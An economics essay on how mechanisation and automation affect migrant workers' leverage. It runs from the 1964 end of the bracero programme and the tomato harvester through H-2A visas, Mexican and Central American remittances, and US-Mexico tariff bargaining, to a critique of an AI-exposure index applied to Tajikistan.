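The wage change in the bottom row is zero, even though a third of the workforce has left, because growers can switch to machines. Suppose that picking 100 acres takes ten workers by hand or two by machine, and that the two methods are equally profitable at the current wage. A district with 1,000 acres and 60 workers will pick 500 acres by hand and 500 by machine. If 20 workers leave, it can pick 250 acres by hand and 750 by machine. Each remaining worker produces as much as before with either method, so no farmer has a reason to pay more. Wages start to rise only when fewer than 20 workers are left and every acre is already picked by machine. For crops that machines can't pick, wages can rise, but only until growers would earn more by planting something else.

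The data matched the bottom row of the table. Farm wages moved similarly in states with many braceros and states with few, and rose more slowly in both than in states with none. The estimated effect of losing the braceros on wages was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data were statistically inconsistent with both of the larger multipliers. Employment of American seasonal workers also did not rise relative to states without braceros. Two years later, Department of Agriculture researchers wrote that neither growers nor the state employment service had managed to recruit people for the braceros' old jobs.

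Clemens and colleagues also checked whether other migrants had taken those jobs. Mexican records show 179,298 braceros leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 returning, which means few stayed illegally. Border apprehensions barely rose for several years, and farms hired few additional Jamaicans or Bahamians.

The paper's headline figure of almost half a million excluded workers describes the programme near its peak. By 1964 the number was well under half that, so much of the adjustment had already happened. But moving the start of the comparison to 1962, when the first big restrictions began, left the results much the same. State averages could also hide wage rises in particular crops or counties, though they would very probably have shown an effect as large as the programme's opponents had expected.

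### Tomatoes, cucumbers and melons

The switch to machines was clearest in canning tomatoes. A harvesting machine cuts the whole plant, so it needs a variety with tough fruit that ripens all at once. A team at the University of California, Davis, developed the variety and the machine, which went on sale around 1960. Few growers bought the machine while they had braceros. Machines picked about 4 per cent of California's canning tomatoes in 1964, about a quarter in 1965, two-thirds in 1966 and 95 per cent in 1968.

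Early tomato harvesters still needed a crew, mostly women, who rode on the machine and sorted the fruit. In the 1970s, electronic sorters eliminated most of those jobs too. Growers have not returned to picking canning tomatoes by hand on a large scale, so the job losses have been permanent.

Mechanical harvesters came slightly too late to prevent a fall in the output of pickling cucumbers. *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), a Working Immigrants blog post, summarises research on Michigan, where growers planted fewer cucumbers in 1965 and 1966. They planted more in 1967, once more of them had the machines, and the crop recovered without the pickers.

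Melons had no such machine. The same post cites the economist Wise's estimates for winter melons: without braceros, production falls by 23 per cent, total employment falls by 22 per cent and wages rise by 67 per cent, while the price of melons rises by only 6 per cent. The post presents these as actual outcomes, but Clemens and colleagues describe Wise's work as a simulation, so it is better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their size. California growers also planted fewer strawberries and less asparagus after 1964. Mexican workers lost jobs whether or not a machine existed, but jobs in crops without a machine could come back if workers did.

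### Did losing the workers bring the machines?

The tomato harvester existed before 1965, so the end of the programme explains its spread better than its invention. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) tests whether losing workers also led to new inventions. San searched the text of American harvesting and mowing equipment patents from 1948 to 1985 for mentions of 16 crops, and assigned each patent to the first crop it mentioned. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 55 per cent for lettuce to 2 per cent for tobacco.

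After 1964, patents rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on foreign workers and hardly at all for those that had relied on them least. There was no such trend before 1965. Each additional percentage point in a crop's share of foreign workers was associated with 3.3 per cent more patents a year. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (about 16 points) was associated with 71 per cent more patents, or nearly three extra a year compared with an average of about four. The gap opened almost immediately, so some of the inventions must have been nearly ready. It lasted at least 15 years, which suggests that inventors also started new projects. The effect was stronger for tasks that took more labour.

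The sample covers only sixteen crops, and a patented machine may never be used on a farm. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers of the sixteen, and crews still cut it by hand. The inventions also did not make up for the growers' loss of workers. Among counties in the states that had used braceros, farm values fell more where farms had depended more on bracero labour.

There is also evidence that losing migrants can reduce invention. *Labor and Invention as Complements* (Davison 2024) finds that after the United States restricted European immigration in the 1920s, inventors and counties that lost more low-skilled immigrants applied for fewer patents. The drop was largest in firms with big workplaces. San argues that the effect can go either way because some inventions replace workers and others make them more productive. Having fewer workers makes the first kind more valuable and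 the second kind less valuable. A tomato harvester is an example of the first kind, while much of the equipment in a 1920s factory presumably needed many people to run it.

By the early 1960s machines already picked most American cotton, so the growers who had once employed large numbers of braceros had less reason to fight for the programme. Mechanisation in cotton therefore helped to end the labour agreement, whereas tomato growers mechanised because the agreement ended. A sending government that watched only for machines already in the fields would have missed the tomato harvester, which was on sale for several years before growers widely adopted it.

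### The H-2A visa

Mexican farm workers returned in large numbers from the 1970s, mostly without papers. Since 1986 farms have also been able to hire seasonal foreign workers on H-2A visas. The visas have no annual cap, but an employer must first show that it can't find enough Americans, and must provide housing and pay for travel. Mexicans receive about nine in ten of these visas.

The H-2A programme has grown from fewer than 100,000 jobs in 2010 to about 400,000 in the fiscal year ending September 2025. The U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2026) counts 349,867 approved jobs in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year. At midyear the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farm lobby, projected a total near 435,000, and has since reported a record. These figures count approved jobs, which outnumber the workers because some jobs go unfilled and some workers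 fill two.

The growth in H-2A jobs partly reflects the loss of other migrants. Unauthorised workers have long made up a large part of the farm workforce, and Harrington (2026), in *Migrants are vital to LI farms. The immigration crackdown is sowing uncertainty*, reports that fear of deportation has driven some on Long Island to leave. When a farm replaces an unauthorised Mexican worker with one on an H-2A visa, the H-2A figures rise but the number of Mexicans at work does not. The supply of farm workers may keep shrinking, and Ray, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Farm Labor Scarcity and its Uneven Impacts on U.S. Crop Producers*, estimate that a fall of 1 per cent a year would raise hiring costs over ten years by 11.1 per cent for growers of specialty crops such as fruit and vegetables.

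The US government sets the minimum wage for H-2A workers by region. In 2025 it ranged from $14.83 an hour in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi to $19.97 in California. Valencia (2025), in *Visa Regulations, Agricultural Employment, and Productivity*, puts the average wage bill for a six-month contract at about $19,500, and the total cost at at least $29,500, including housing, travel and fees.

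Valencia also compares neighbouring counties on either side of state borders between 2002 and 2022 to test whether a higher visa wage leads to more machinery. The study estimates that a 1 per cent rise in the visa wage raised the value of a county's farm machinery by 1.2 per cent. The number of machines did not change, so farms were apparently buying better ones. Employment did not fall. This is the closest present-day parallel to the bracero result, but some of the estimates are hard to believe, such as a 4.6 per cent increase in crop sales from the same 1 per cent wage rise. It seems more likely that farms were already doing better on the side of the border where the visa wage rose, which would also explain some of the increase in machinery value.

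A rule that took effect in October 2025 moved in the other direction. It lets employers pay H-2A workers the lower of two rates for less skilled work and deduct some costs from their pay. *How the Government's Obligation to Keep Foreign Workers Safe Collided With Its* (Blau, 2026), an account of the lobbying behind such changes, describes lawyers and lobbyists telling farmers in 2025 that the Trump administration could make foreign workers cheaper and easier to hire. *One U.S. visa program is growing rapidly* (Bustillo, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress have begun to discuss expanding the programme but face obstacles.

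Cheaper visa workers weaken the case for buying robots, but the administration has also said it wants robots. In July 2025 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, ruled out an amnesty for farm workers and said the long-run answer was automation. She added that millions of able-bodied adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, could work. The experience of 1965 supports her point about automation more than her point about American workers. Americans did not take the braceros' jobs, even though state and federal agencies tried to recruit them.

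### Robots against pickers

Machines already harvest most large American crops, including grain, cotton and canning tomatoes. People still pick most fruit and vegetables sold fresh, because buyers reject bruised produce and because the crop doesn't ripen all at once, so a machine has to pick out what is ripe.

Robots have been much slower than people at picking apples. An experimental robot that engineers at Washington State University described in 2017 took six seconds per apple and picked 84 per cent of those it tried, while a practised human takes roughly two seconds. At the H-2A cost of $29,500 for six months, a picker costs about $28 an hour, or 1.6 cents an apple. To match that, a robot arm at six seconds per apple could cost no more than about $9 an hour, including its share of the vehicle, repairs and supervision. If the arm worked 20 hours a day through a ten-week harvest, it could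 cost up to about $13,000 a season, or twice that if it picked twice as fast. This estimate leaves out the cost of picking the fruit the robot misses.

Robots have therefore been competing on hours worked and arms per vehicle as much as on speed. Abundant Robotics, whose machine sucked apples off the branch, reached a commercial harvest in New Zealand in 2019 but closed in 2021.

In 2020, a Norwegian team's two-armed strawberry-picking robot took 4.6 seconds per berry, and its success rate ranged from about 50 to 97 per cent depending on how much the leaves and other berries got in the way. It worked on plants grown in raised trays under plastic tunnels. Most American strawberries grow in beds on open ground in California, where the fruit is harder to see and reach, and pickers also sort it into the boxes it will be sold in. Indoor growers, which can arrange their plants to suit a robot,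 acquired the technology of two American strawberry-robot companies, Traptic and Tortuga. Lettuce farms have gone further in mechanising weeding and thinning, but people still do most of the cutting and packing.

These speeds come from prototypes several years old, and the AI that guides such machines has improved a great deal since. But farms are requesting record numbers of visa workers, 81 per cent of them for crop, nursery and greenhouse labour, which suggests that robots are not yet taking over the harvest. That could change quickly. The tomato harvester went from picking 4 per cent of the crop to 95 per cent in four years, because the design was finished and growers suddenly needed it.

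### Who holds the leverage

Mexican workers still have some leverage in crops that ripen unevenly and bruise easily, such as fresh strawberries, lettuce and apples. They have almost none in canning tomatoes and cotton, which machines harvest. Their leverage is greatest at harvest. According to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *H-2A Use Reaches a Record, Delays Mean More than Ever*, each day's delay in a worker's arrival can cost a farm $300 to $400, at least twice what the worker would earn that day.

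Mexican farm workers on H-2A visas can rarely bargain with their employers. The visa ties a worker to one employer, and if he loses the job he normally has to go home. The people who hired him decide whether he comes back next season. Even without machines, growers can recruit in Guatemala instead, and supermarkets can buy fruit from farms in Mexico, where wages are far lower. Machines can also shift jobs to workers from other countries. Equipment operators fill about a tenth of H-2A jobs, and many of the people driving the largest machines come from South Africa, the second-largest source of H-2A workers.

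Recruiters and labour contractors are in a better position because they control access to the jobs. Two of the four largest H-2A employers on the Labor Department's list are contractors, Fresh Harvest and Foothill Packing, and the other two are growers' associations. Charging workers for a job is illegal, but it happens. Farm Policy News' *H-2A Guest Farmworker Certifications up 17% So Far in 2026* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that describes a history of fraud, labour trafficking and abuse in the programme.

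The main exception is in North Carolina, where the growers' association is the largest H-2A employer in the country, with 9,590 approved jobs. Its workers have had a union contract since 2004, which the Farm Labor Organizing Committee won after a long boycott of a pickle company that bought the growers' cucumbers. The contract gives workers a way to complain and a claim to be rehired. The union's leverage came from American shoppers as much as from the growers' need for harvest labour, and no government was involved.

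Mexico's government has almost no formal role in the H-2A programme. In Canada's equivalent scheme, Mexican officials select the workers and negotiate the contract every year, but under H-2A, employers and their agents choose the workers and the US government writes the rules. The Farm Bureau's figures imply that farms would lose $30 million to $40 million a day if Mexico held back 100,000 workers at the peak of the harvest, which in theory is a serious threat. To carry it out, Mexico would have to stop its own citizens from taking jobs that pay several times what they could earn at home. Mexican soldiers tried to do this at Mexicali in 1954 and failed.

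## Mexican remittances and bargaining with Washington

Only about one in twenty Mexicans working in the United States is a farm worker. Most of the others build, cook, clean, drive or work in factories and warehouses. The Mexican government can't realistically withhold any of these workers, but it can withhold help with border enforcement, which has given it much more leverage than labour in recent disputes with Washington.

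### How much money comes home

Remittances to Mexico fell by 3.9 per cent, from $65.0 billion in 2024 to $62.5 billion in 2025, ending eleven years of growth. These revised figures come from *Remesas suman 3 meses al alza, pese a la adversidad* (2026) by Juan José Li Ng, an economist at the bank BBVA. In *Ingresos y Egresos por Remesas, diciembre de 2025* (2026), the central bank, Banco de México (Banxico), originally reported a fall of 4.6 per cent.

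Remittances have partly recovered since then. El Economista's *Remesas superan los 6,000 millones de dólares en octubre* (2026) puts the total for January to October 2026 at $53.3 billion, 2.6 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. BBVA expects $64.1 billion for the full year, still below the 2024 total, and $66.7 billion in 2027, according to El Economista's *Remesas acelerarían su crecimiento a 4.1% en el 2027* (2026).

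Remittances were 3.4 per cent of Mexico's GDP in 2025, down from a peak of 4.0 per cent in 2021 and 2022. This is low compared with the most remittance-dependent countries, but the share varies widely between Mexican states. The GDP shares below are from Li Ng's *Remesas representan 13.9 % del PIB estatal en Guerrero y Chiapas* (2026), and the household shares are from a research note by the Center for Latin American Monetary Studies (CEMLA, 2026).

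| | Remittances as share of GDP, 2025 | Households receiving remittances, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guerrero | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| Chiapas | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Oaxaca | 10.7% | 18.8% |
| Michoacán | 10.5% | 31.8% |
| Zacatecas | 9.9% | 18.8% |
| Jalisco | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| Mexico | 3.4% | 11.3% |

Jalisco receives the third-most remittances of any Mexican state, but its economy is large, so they make up a smaller share of GDP than in Chiapas. In Chiapas, one household in seven receives remittances, and the state is so poor that they amount to a seventh of its GDP. Cervantes González, Ortega and Jiménez (2025) estimate that remittances were worth about 0.5 per cent of GDP in Campeche in 2024. A collapse in remittances would be disastrous for the south and west of Mexico but manageable for the country as a whole.

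### Why the money fell in 2025

CEMLA (2026) estimated the total pay of Mexican-born workers in the United States and the share of it that they send home by combining Banxico's data with an American household survey:

| | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total pay | $227bn | $341bn | $374bn | $369bn |
| Share sent home | 10.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| Remittances from the US | $24.3bn | $60.9bn | $62.5bn | $60.0bn |

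Total pay fell by 1.2 per cent in 2025 and remittances from the United States fell by 4.0 per cent, so lower pay explains a little under a third of the fall in remittances. (These figures predate Banxico's revision, which would make the fall smaller and the part due to pay somewhat larger.) The rest came from a fall in the share of pay sent home, but part of that does not reflect Mexican workers sending less. In recent years Mexico also received money meant for Central and South Americans on their way north, and that money largely disappeared in 2025 when the route closed.

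Deportations explain less of the change in remittances than one might expect. Mexico recorded 160,000 deportations of its citizens from the United States in 2025, down from 206,000 in 2024, as Li Ng (2026) shows in *¿Aumentaron las deportaciones de mexicanos desde Estados Unidos?* But more of them now come from the US interior, and migrants who have lived there for years have probably sent home a lot of money, whereas those the Border Patrol catches on the way in have not yet sent any.

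Deportations are too few to explain most of the fall in remittance transfers to Mexico. The number of transfers was 9.5 million lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year to March 2025, according to Cervantes González (2026), in *El ingreso anual por remesas de los seis principales países receptores latinoamericanos*. If a regular sender makes ten transfers a year, the roughly 175,000 people deported between February 2025 and February 2026 would account for 1.75 million of that fall, less than a fifth, even if all of them had been regular senders.

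Fear of arrest probably reduced remittances more than deportation itself did. CEMLA lists among the causes people staying away from work to avoid arrest and others going home voluntarily. It also found that Mexican men's annual pay fell by 5.2 per cent between the second quarter of 2025 and the end of the year, while women's hardly changed. Workplace arrests in trades such as construction could explain that pattern, but so could a slump in building.

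A slower cause is the ageing of Mexican migrants. The Mexican-born population of the United States fell by about 500,000 between 2015 and 2024, and *La demografía del grupo migratorio mexicano en Estados Unidos* (Cervantes González and Ortega, 2025) describes how it is ageing as fewer young people arrive. The average age is now 46 for men and 48 for women. Older migrants often have less reason to send money home because they have brought their families over or lost the parents they used to support. In late 2025 BBVA Research (2025) argued that the underlying problem was the lack of new arrivals in American jobs, which enforcement had worsened but not caused.

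Central America provides a useful comparison, because its migrants live in the same country and do similar work:

| | Remittances, 2025 | Change on 2024 | Change in US migrant population, 2015–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | $62.5bn | −3.9% | −4.3% |
| Guatemala | $25.5bn | +18.7% | +47.2% |
| Honduras | $12.2bn | +25.3% | +65.9% |
| El Salvador | $10.0bn | +17.8% | +13.9% |

If automation or a weak American economy had reduced demand for migrant labour in general, remittances to these countries should have fallen too. Instead they reached a record, because these countries had more young migrants in the United States and because those migrants sent extra money in case they were deported. Li Ng guesses that Central Americans may have taken jobs that Mexicans had left. None of these sources lists automation among the causes of the fall in remittances to Mexico, and the comparison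 suggests that they are right.

#### The exchange rate

Families spend remittances in pesos, so dollar totals are a poor guide to what they can buy. Cervantes González and Ortega (2026) calculate in *De 2020 a 2025 el ingreso de México por remesas aumentó* that remittances rose by 48 per cent in dollars between 2020 and 2025, but by less than 1 per cent in pesos after inflation. In October 2026 Diario de Yucatán's *Cae valor de remesas* (2026) reported minutes from a Banxico meeting in which a board member said that remittances had lost more than 20 per cent of their purchasing power in a year and a half. Vanguardia's *Las remesas pierden más del 20 % de poder adquisitivo en México* (2026) links the loss to the peso strengthening past 17 to the dollar.

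Mexico received $6.1 billion in remittances in October 2026, the most in any month since September 2024. This was 6.3 per cent more than a year earlier in dollars but only 2.2 per cent more in pesos, before adjusting for inflation. Badillo (2026) reports in *Remesas crecen 6.3% en octubre* that the whole increase came from larger transfers, since the number of transfers fell. That fits an ageing group of senders trying to keep up with prices at home.

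#### The American tax

The 1 per cent US tax on remittances that began in January 2026 applies to senders of any nationality, including US citizens, but only when they pay with cash, a money order, a cashier's cheque or something similar. Transfers funded from an American bank account or by an American debit or credit card are exempt. The House of Representatives had passed an earlier version that would have charged non-citizens 3.5 per cent.

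BBVA Research's *Yearbook of Migration and Remittances Mexico 2025* (2025) expected the US tax on cash remittances to have little effect on Mexico because 85 per cent of Mexican migrants have a bank account. If the other 15 per cent sent an average amount and were taxed on all of it, they would pay about $90 million a year on total remittances of $60 billion. The amount of tax could be higher, since some people with accounts still pay cash at a shop counter out of habit. Banxico found that 99.1 per cent of remittances arrive electronically, but this doesn't show how many are taxed, because a migrant can hand over cash in Chicago for a transfer that reaches Mexico electronically.

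Remittances rose in December 2025 and dipped in January 2026, and Li Ng suspects that people sent money early to avoid the tax.

### The jobs and the machines

Mexican-born workers are spread across many trades. The shares below are rounded from US Census Bureau surveys, and companies already sell the machines or operate them commercially.

| Work | Rough share of Mexican-born workers | What machines do commercially | What people still mostly do |
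| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 1 in 5 | Mark out floors, tie steel bars on bridge decks, finish plasterboard on some large sites | Framing, roofing, plumbing, repairs |
| Transport and warehouses | 1 in 8 | Carry shelves, sort parcels, drive taxis in several cities and some freight in Texas | Unloading mixed goods, delivering to the door |
| Cleaning and gardening | 1 in 10 | Scrub open floors in shops and airports, mow lawns | Bathrooms, kitchens, hotel rooms |
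| Food preparation | 1 in 10 | Take orders, wash dishes, run fryers in a few chains | Cooking varied menus, clearing tables |
| Factories | 1 in 10 | Weld, paint, pack, debone chickens | Trimming meat, sewing, fiddly assembly |
| Farms | 1 in 20 | Harvest grain, cotton and canning tomatoes | Picking fresh fruit and vegetables |

Driving and warehouse work look most vulnerable over the next few years because machines can take over the whole task. A robot that finishes plasterboard still needs someone to hang the boards, move the machine and do the corners. By the logic of the earlier bargaining example, such a robot may not reduce what a builder is willing to pay a migrant.

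The best historical evidence is about Central Americans and Dominicans, whose jobs resemble those of Mexicans. *The Impact of Technology on Migration to the United States*, a World Bank study by Viollaz, Laguinge and Moroz (2025), finds that recent migrants from these countries moved out of routine factory jobs and into construction and serving over the past fifty years. It also finds that robot adoption in the United States between 2000 and 2019 had no effect on how many came, but reduced demand for the better educated among them after 2010.

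This is only partly reassuring, because those robots were mostly arms bolted to a factory floor and could hardly have displaced roofers. Viollaz and colleagues think these migrants are less vulnerable than others to language models but more vulnerable to mobile robots, which had barely reached the market in the years they studied.

### Factory jobs in Mexico

For many Mexicans near the border, the alternative to migrating is a job in a factory that exports to the United States. Robots in the United States can therefore weaken migrants' bargaining position by doing work that used to go to Mexico, even if they replace no migrants.

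Two studies tested whether this had happened. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) compared local labour markets across Mexico up to 2015. Employment did worse in places whose export industries competed with more American robots, and exports fell there too. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler used Mexican exports by municipality between 2004 and 2014 to estimate that one extra robot per thousand American workers reduced growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. The increase in robots was about half that, so the implied loss over the decade was a little over 3 per cent.

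The second study found no overall effect on employment. Factory jobs fell in areas where many jobs were easy to automate and rose elsewhere. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they cover different years and measure exposure differently. Together they support the fairly modest conclusion that American robots reduced Mexico's exports somewhat and eliminated a good many jobs in some towns.

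Both studies cover an earlier generation of robots. Trade has since grown a great deal, and in 2023 Mexico overtook China as the largest source of American imports, but factory employment has done less well. Export plants in Ciudad Juárez, the largest cluster on the border, have shed tens of thousands of jobs since 2023. Robots may have contributed, but so did tariffs, the strong peso and higher wages. The minimum wage in the border zone rose from 88 pesos a day in 2018 to 441 in 2026.

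The higher wage gives anyone who can get one of these jobs a better fallback, which helps explain why fewer Mexicans go north. It also makes robots a better investment, whether in Ohio or Juárez. Factories prefer young recruits, so a man deported at 46 may not be able to get one of these jobs.

### Trading border enforcement for tariff relief

Mexico has sometimes tried to bargain over its workers directly. In 2001 Presidents Vicente Fox and George W. Bush discussed legal status for Mexicans in the United States and a larger guest-worker programme, but the talks ended after the attacks of 11 September. In their bargaining since then, Washington has mostly wanted Mexico to stop migrants from other countries, take back deportees and act against drug traffickers, while Mexico has wanted access to the American market, which buys more than 80 per cent of its exports. Those exports bring in over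 $500 billion a year, about eight times as much as remittances.

On 30 May 2019 Donald Trump threatened a 5 per cent tariff on all imports from Mexico, rising in steps to 25 per cent by October unless Mexico stopped migrants crossing the border. Eight days later the two governments reached a deal. Mexico promised to deploy its National Guard, especially near Guatemala, and to let the United States send asylum seekers back to wait in Mexico from anywhere along the border. Trump dropped the threatened tariff. American officials stopped about 144,000 people at the border in May and about 53,000 in September, though part of that drop was seasonal.

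Mexico avoided the concession it feared most, a treaty requiring it to handle the asylum claims of people who passed through the country, but it gained nothing for Mexicans working in the United States. Mexico, the smaller partner, moved quickly, as Hirschman would have predicted.

In the next round of bargaining, President Claudia Sheinbaum agreed on 3 February 2025 to send 10,000 National Guard troops to the northern border in return for a month's delay to a 25 per cent tariff due to start the next day. The tariff took effect on 4 March anyway. Two days later Trump exempted goods that met the rules of the North American trade agreement, which made up a large share of Mexico's exports.

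It is hard to say how much the troops had to do with the exemption. Canada got the same exemption on the same day after contributing much less at the border, which suggests that American carmakers' need for parts mattered more. But in August Trump raised the tariff on other Canadian goods to 35 per cent and left Mexico's at 25. By then Mexico had also handed over dozens of jailed cartel figures, and Canada had angered Trump in several unrelated ways, so the difference can't be credited to border enforcement alone. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, though presidents can tax imports under other laws.

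Automation does not directly affect Mexico's role in controlling migration to the United States. Robots that do construction work, such as hanging plasterboard, cannot stop Venezuelan families in Chiapas or accept deportation flights. The US government uses hundreds of automated surveillance towers along the border, but they only report crossings.

American policy has reduced the value of Mexico's help in stopping migrants. Mexican officials found 125,000 migrants without papers in May 2024 and about 5,000 a month from April 2025. Li Ng attributes the fall mainly to the US decision to stop receiving asylum seekers. BBVA Research (2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Border Patrol was making only 6,500 arrests a month at the Mexican border. When few people are trying to cross, stopping them is worth less to Washington. Mexico's bargaining position would improve if the numbers rose again,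 but its government has promised to keep them low.

#### The 2026 review of the trade agreement

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement took effect in July 2020 and required the three governments to review it on 1 July 2026. If all three confirm that they want to continue it, the agreement runs until 2042. If any of them declines, they must review it every year, and without an extension it expires in 2036.

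The arrangement favours Washington because uncertainty about the agreement's future hurts Mexico even if Washington never ends it. A company choosing between Monterrey and Texas for a plant with a twenty-year life may pick Texas if it can't be sure of tariff-free access from Mexico after 2036.

Under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, a vehicle avoids tariffs only if 40 to 45 per cent of its value comes from workers who earn at least $16 an hour, far more than most Mexican car workers make. The rule pushes work towards American plants, where high wages already make robots worthwhile. If the United States obtained a stricter version, Mexico could lose factory jobs to machines in those plants.

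### Would weaker demand for migrants make expulsion cheaper?

Automation arguably weakens Mexico even if labour is not what it bargains with. American employers who need Mexican workers lobby against expelling them, and similar pressure from employers helped Mozambique's miners in 1986. If machines could do the work, the employers would stop objecting. Washington would then face less opposition at home if it threatened mass deportation, and Mexico would have more reason to fear the threat. Cotton growers' support for the bracero programme faded for the same reason.

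In June 2025, after complaints from employers, the Trump administration paused immigration raids on farms, hotels and restaurants, but it reversed the decision within days. Immigration officers removed 320,000 people of all nationalities in the 2025 fiscal year, the most in twelve years, when machines had replaced few migrant workers. Employers' need for workers slowed enforcement a little but did not stop it, so the protection that automation could take away was already fairly weak.

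CEMLA's figures also suggest that expelling Mexican workers would remain costly for the United States even with better machines, because machines can replace the workers' labour but not their spending. Mexican workers sent home about $60 billion of the $369 billion they earned in 2025. The other 84 per cent went on rent, food, taxes and savings, nearly all of it in the United States. For every dollar Mexico loses when workers are expelled, the United States loses about five dollars in spending, taxes and savings, and about six dollars' worth of work goes undone unless other workers or machines do it.

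More deportations would also make Washington more dependent on Mexico in one respect. The United States often can't send Venezuelans or Cubans straight home, and Mexico can choose whether to accept them.

The argument that automation could erode the bargaining power of labour-exporting countries seems to get the direction of the effect right but overstate its size, at least for Mexico, whose exports to the United States are worth far more to it than its migrants' remittances. The argument is much stronger for Mexico's southern neighbours.

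### Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador

Remittances, most of them from the United States, are worth roughly a fifth of GDP in Guatemala and more than a quarter in Honduras and El Salvador. If remittances fell by 10 per cent, Mexico would lose income equal to about 0.3 per cent of GDP and Honduras about 3 per cent.

Guatemala's remittances quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, and Honduras's more than tripled. The official count of Guatemalan migrants can't be right, because Guatemala's $25.5 billion in remittances would come to almost $19,000 for each of the 1.37 million Guatemalans the Census Bureau counted in 2024, including children, compared with about $5,400 per Mexican. The survey presumably misses a lot of Guatemalans, many of them recent arrivals without papers, who are also the people the US government can most easily deport.

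Forecasts of a sharp fall have so far been wrong. A study that Huang cites forecast that remittances to Latin America would be more than 10 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2024. In the first four months of 2026, remittances to Honduras grew by 14 per cent from a year earlier, those to Guatemala by 10 per cent and those to El Salvador by 7 per cent. Some of that growth is still precautionary saving, which could reverse quickly, and growth has slowed in all three countries.

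Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras have also used cooperation on migration enforcement to bargain with Washington, but from a weaker position than Mexico's. In July 2019, when Guatemala's highest court blocked a deal to take asylum seekers from other countries, Trump threatened tariffs, a travel ban and fees on remittances. Guatemala signed within the week. In 2025 it agreed to accept 40 per cent more deportation flights. El Salvador went further and jailed people deported by the United States in return for a fee. In January 2025 President Xiomara Castro of Honduras suggested that American troops might have to leave their base there if mass deportations went ahead. Within months her government was cooperating, but the Trump administration still moved to end the temporary legal status of tens of thousands of Hondurans.

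Mexico's factories, roads north and border with the United States give it leverage to offset a threat to its migrants. Honduras sells clothing, coffee and car wiring that American buyers could find elsewhere, and it hosts a military base that the United States could probably manage without. Its main asset in the American economy is the labour of Honduran roofers, cleaners and cooks, which its government has never found a way to use in bargaining. If mobile robots become able to do that work, the first damage will be to the remittances Honduran families receive.

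## Tajik workers in Russia and how exposure is measured

Tajikistan depends on remittances even more than Honduras does, and nearly all of its migrants go to Russia. Remittances were 47.9 per cent of Tajik GDP in 2024. The World Bank's figure for 2025 is about 46 per cent, as reported by the Russian news site Yuzhny Federalny in *Всемирный банк: В РФ мигранты зарабатывают втрое больше, чем на родине в Таджикистане* (2026). If remittances fell by a tenth, the country would lose income equal to almost 5 per cent of GDP.

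Tajikistan is also the main example in *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the most direct attempt so far to measure how AI abroad could affect remittance-dependent countries. The paper concludes that remittances turn Tajikistan from one of the less exposed countries into one of the more exposed. That conclusion depends on treating Tajik builders as if they held average Russian jobs. With a more realistic mix of jobs, remittances slightly lower Tajikistan's exposure to the kind of AI that the paper measures. Its exposure to robots is much higher.

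### How the index works

To build the index, ILO researchers took a Polish database that splits occupations into 29,753 tasks and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers then trained a model to predict scores for the other tasks. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, so a job with four tasks scoring 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 gets 0.3.

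Murugan and colleagues combined these scores with ILO employment figures for 40 broad groups of occupations in 141 countries:

n = Σ(cⱼ × eⱼ) ÷ Σcⱼ

Here *cⱼ* is the number of people working in group *j*, *eⱼ* is the group's exposure score, and *n* is the country's score. A country with 70 farmers scoring 0.15 and 30 office workers scoring 0.40 would score 0.225. The actual scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Tajikistan scores 0.222, higher than about a fifth of the countries, and Russia scores 0.298, higher than about three-quarters.

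The index closely tracks the share of a country's workers in white-collar jobs, which explains 91 per cent of the variation in its score. Murugan and colleagues also checked the index against how much people in each country use Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools. It predicted usage well, but it added almost nothing to a prediction based on white-collar share and income per head.

Murugan and colleagues stress that a high exposure score is not a forecast of job losses, as do Merola, Ernst and colleagues in the ILO brief *Workers' exposure to AI*. People also use AI for much less than it could do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated that language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while people were using Claude for 33 per cent of them. Models have since improved and their use has spread, so the gap may be narrower now.

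### Adding the remittances

Murugan and colleagues accounted for remittances by looking at which countries the money comes from. In the 2021 World Bank table they used, Russia accounts for $2.31 billion of Tajikistan's $2.92 billion in remittances, or 79 per cent. Including remittances raises Tajikistan's score from 0.222 to 0.300. Scores rise for 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 per cent of GDP.

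The 18 out of 19 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because migrants mostly move from poorer countries to richer ones, which have more office workers and so higher exposure scores. Almost any adjustment of this kind would raise the scores of remittance-dependent countries, whatever jobs their migrants did.

Russia's 79 per cent share is also an estimate, because the World Bank does not track individual transfers between pairs of countries. It divides each country's total remittances according to where its migrants live and how rich those places are. Tajikistan's remittances had more than doubled by 2024, to $6.8 billion, and Russia's share may have changed. Kazakhstan, the second most popular destination for Tajik workers, isn't among the 141 countries with a score.

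A bigger problem is that the adjusted score appears to give no weight to jobs in Tajikistan. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a formula for the adjustment, but the result is consistent with a weighted average of the scores of the countries that send the money. If Russia has a weight of 79 per cent and a score of 0.298, and the other source countries average about 0.31 (Germany, the only other one named, scores 0.333), that average is 0.300.

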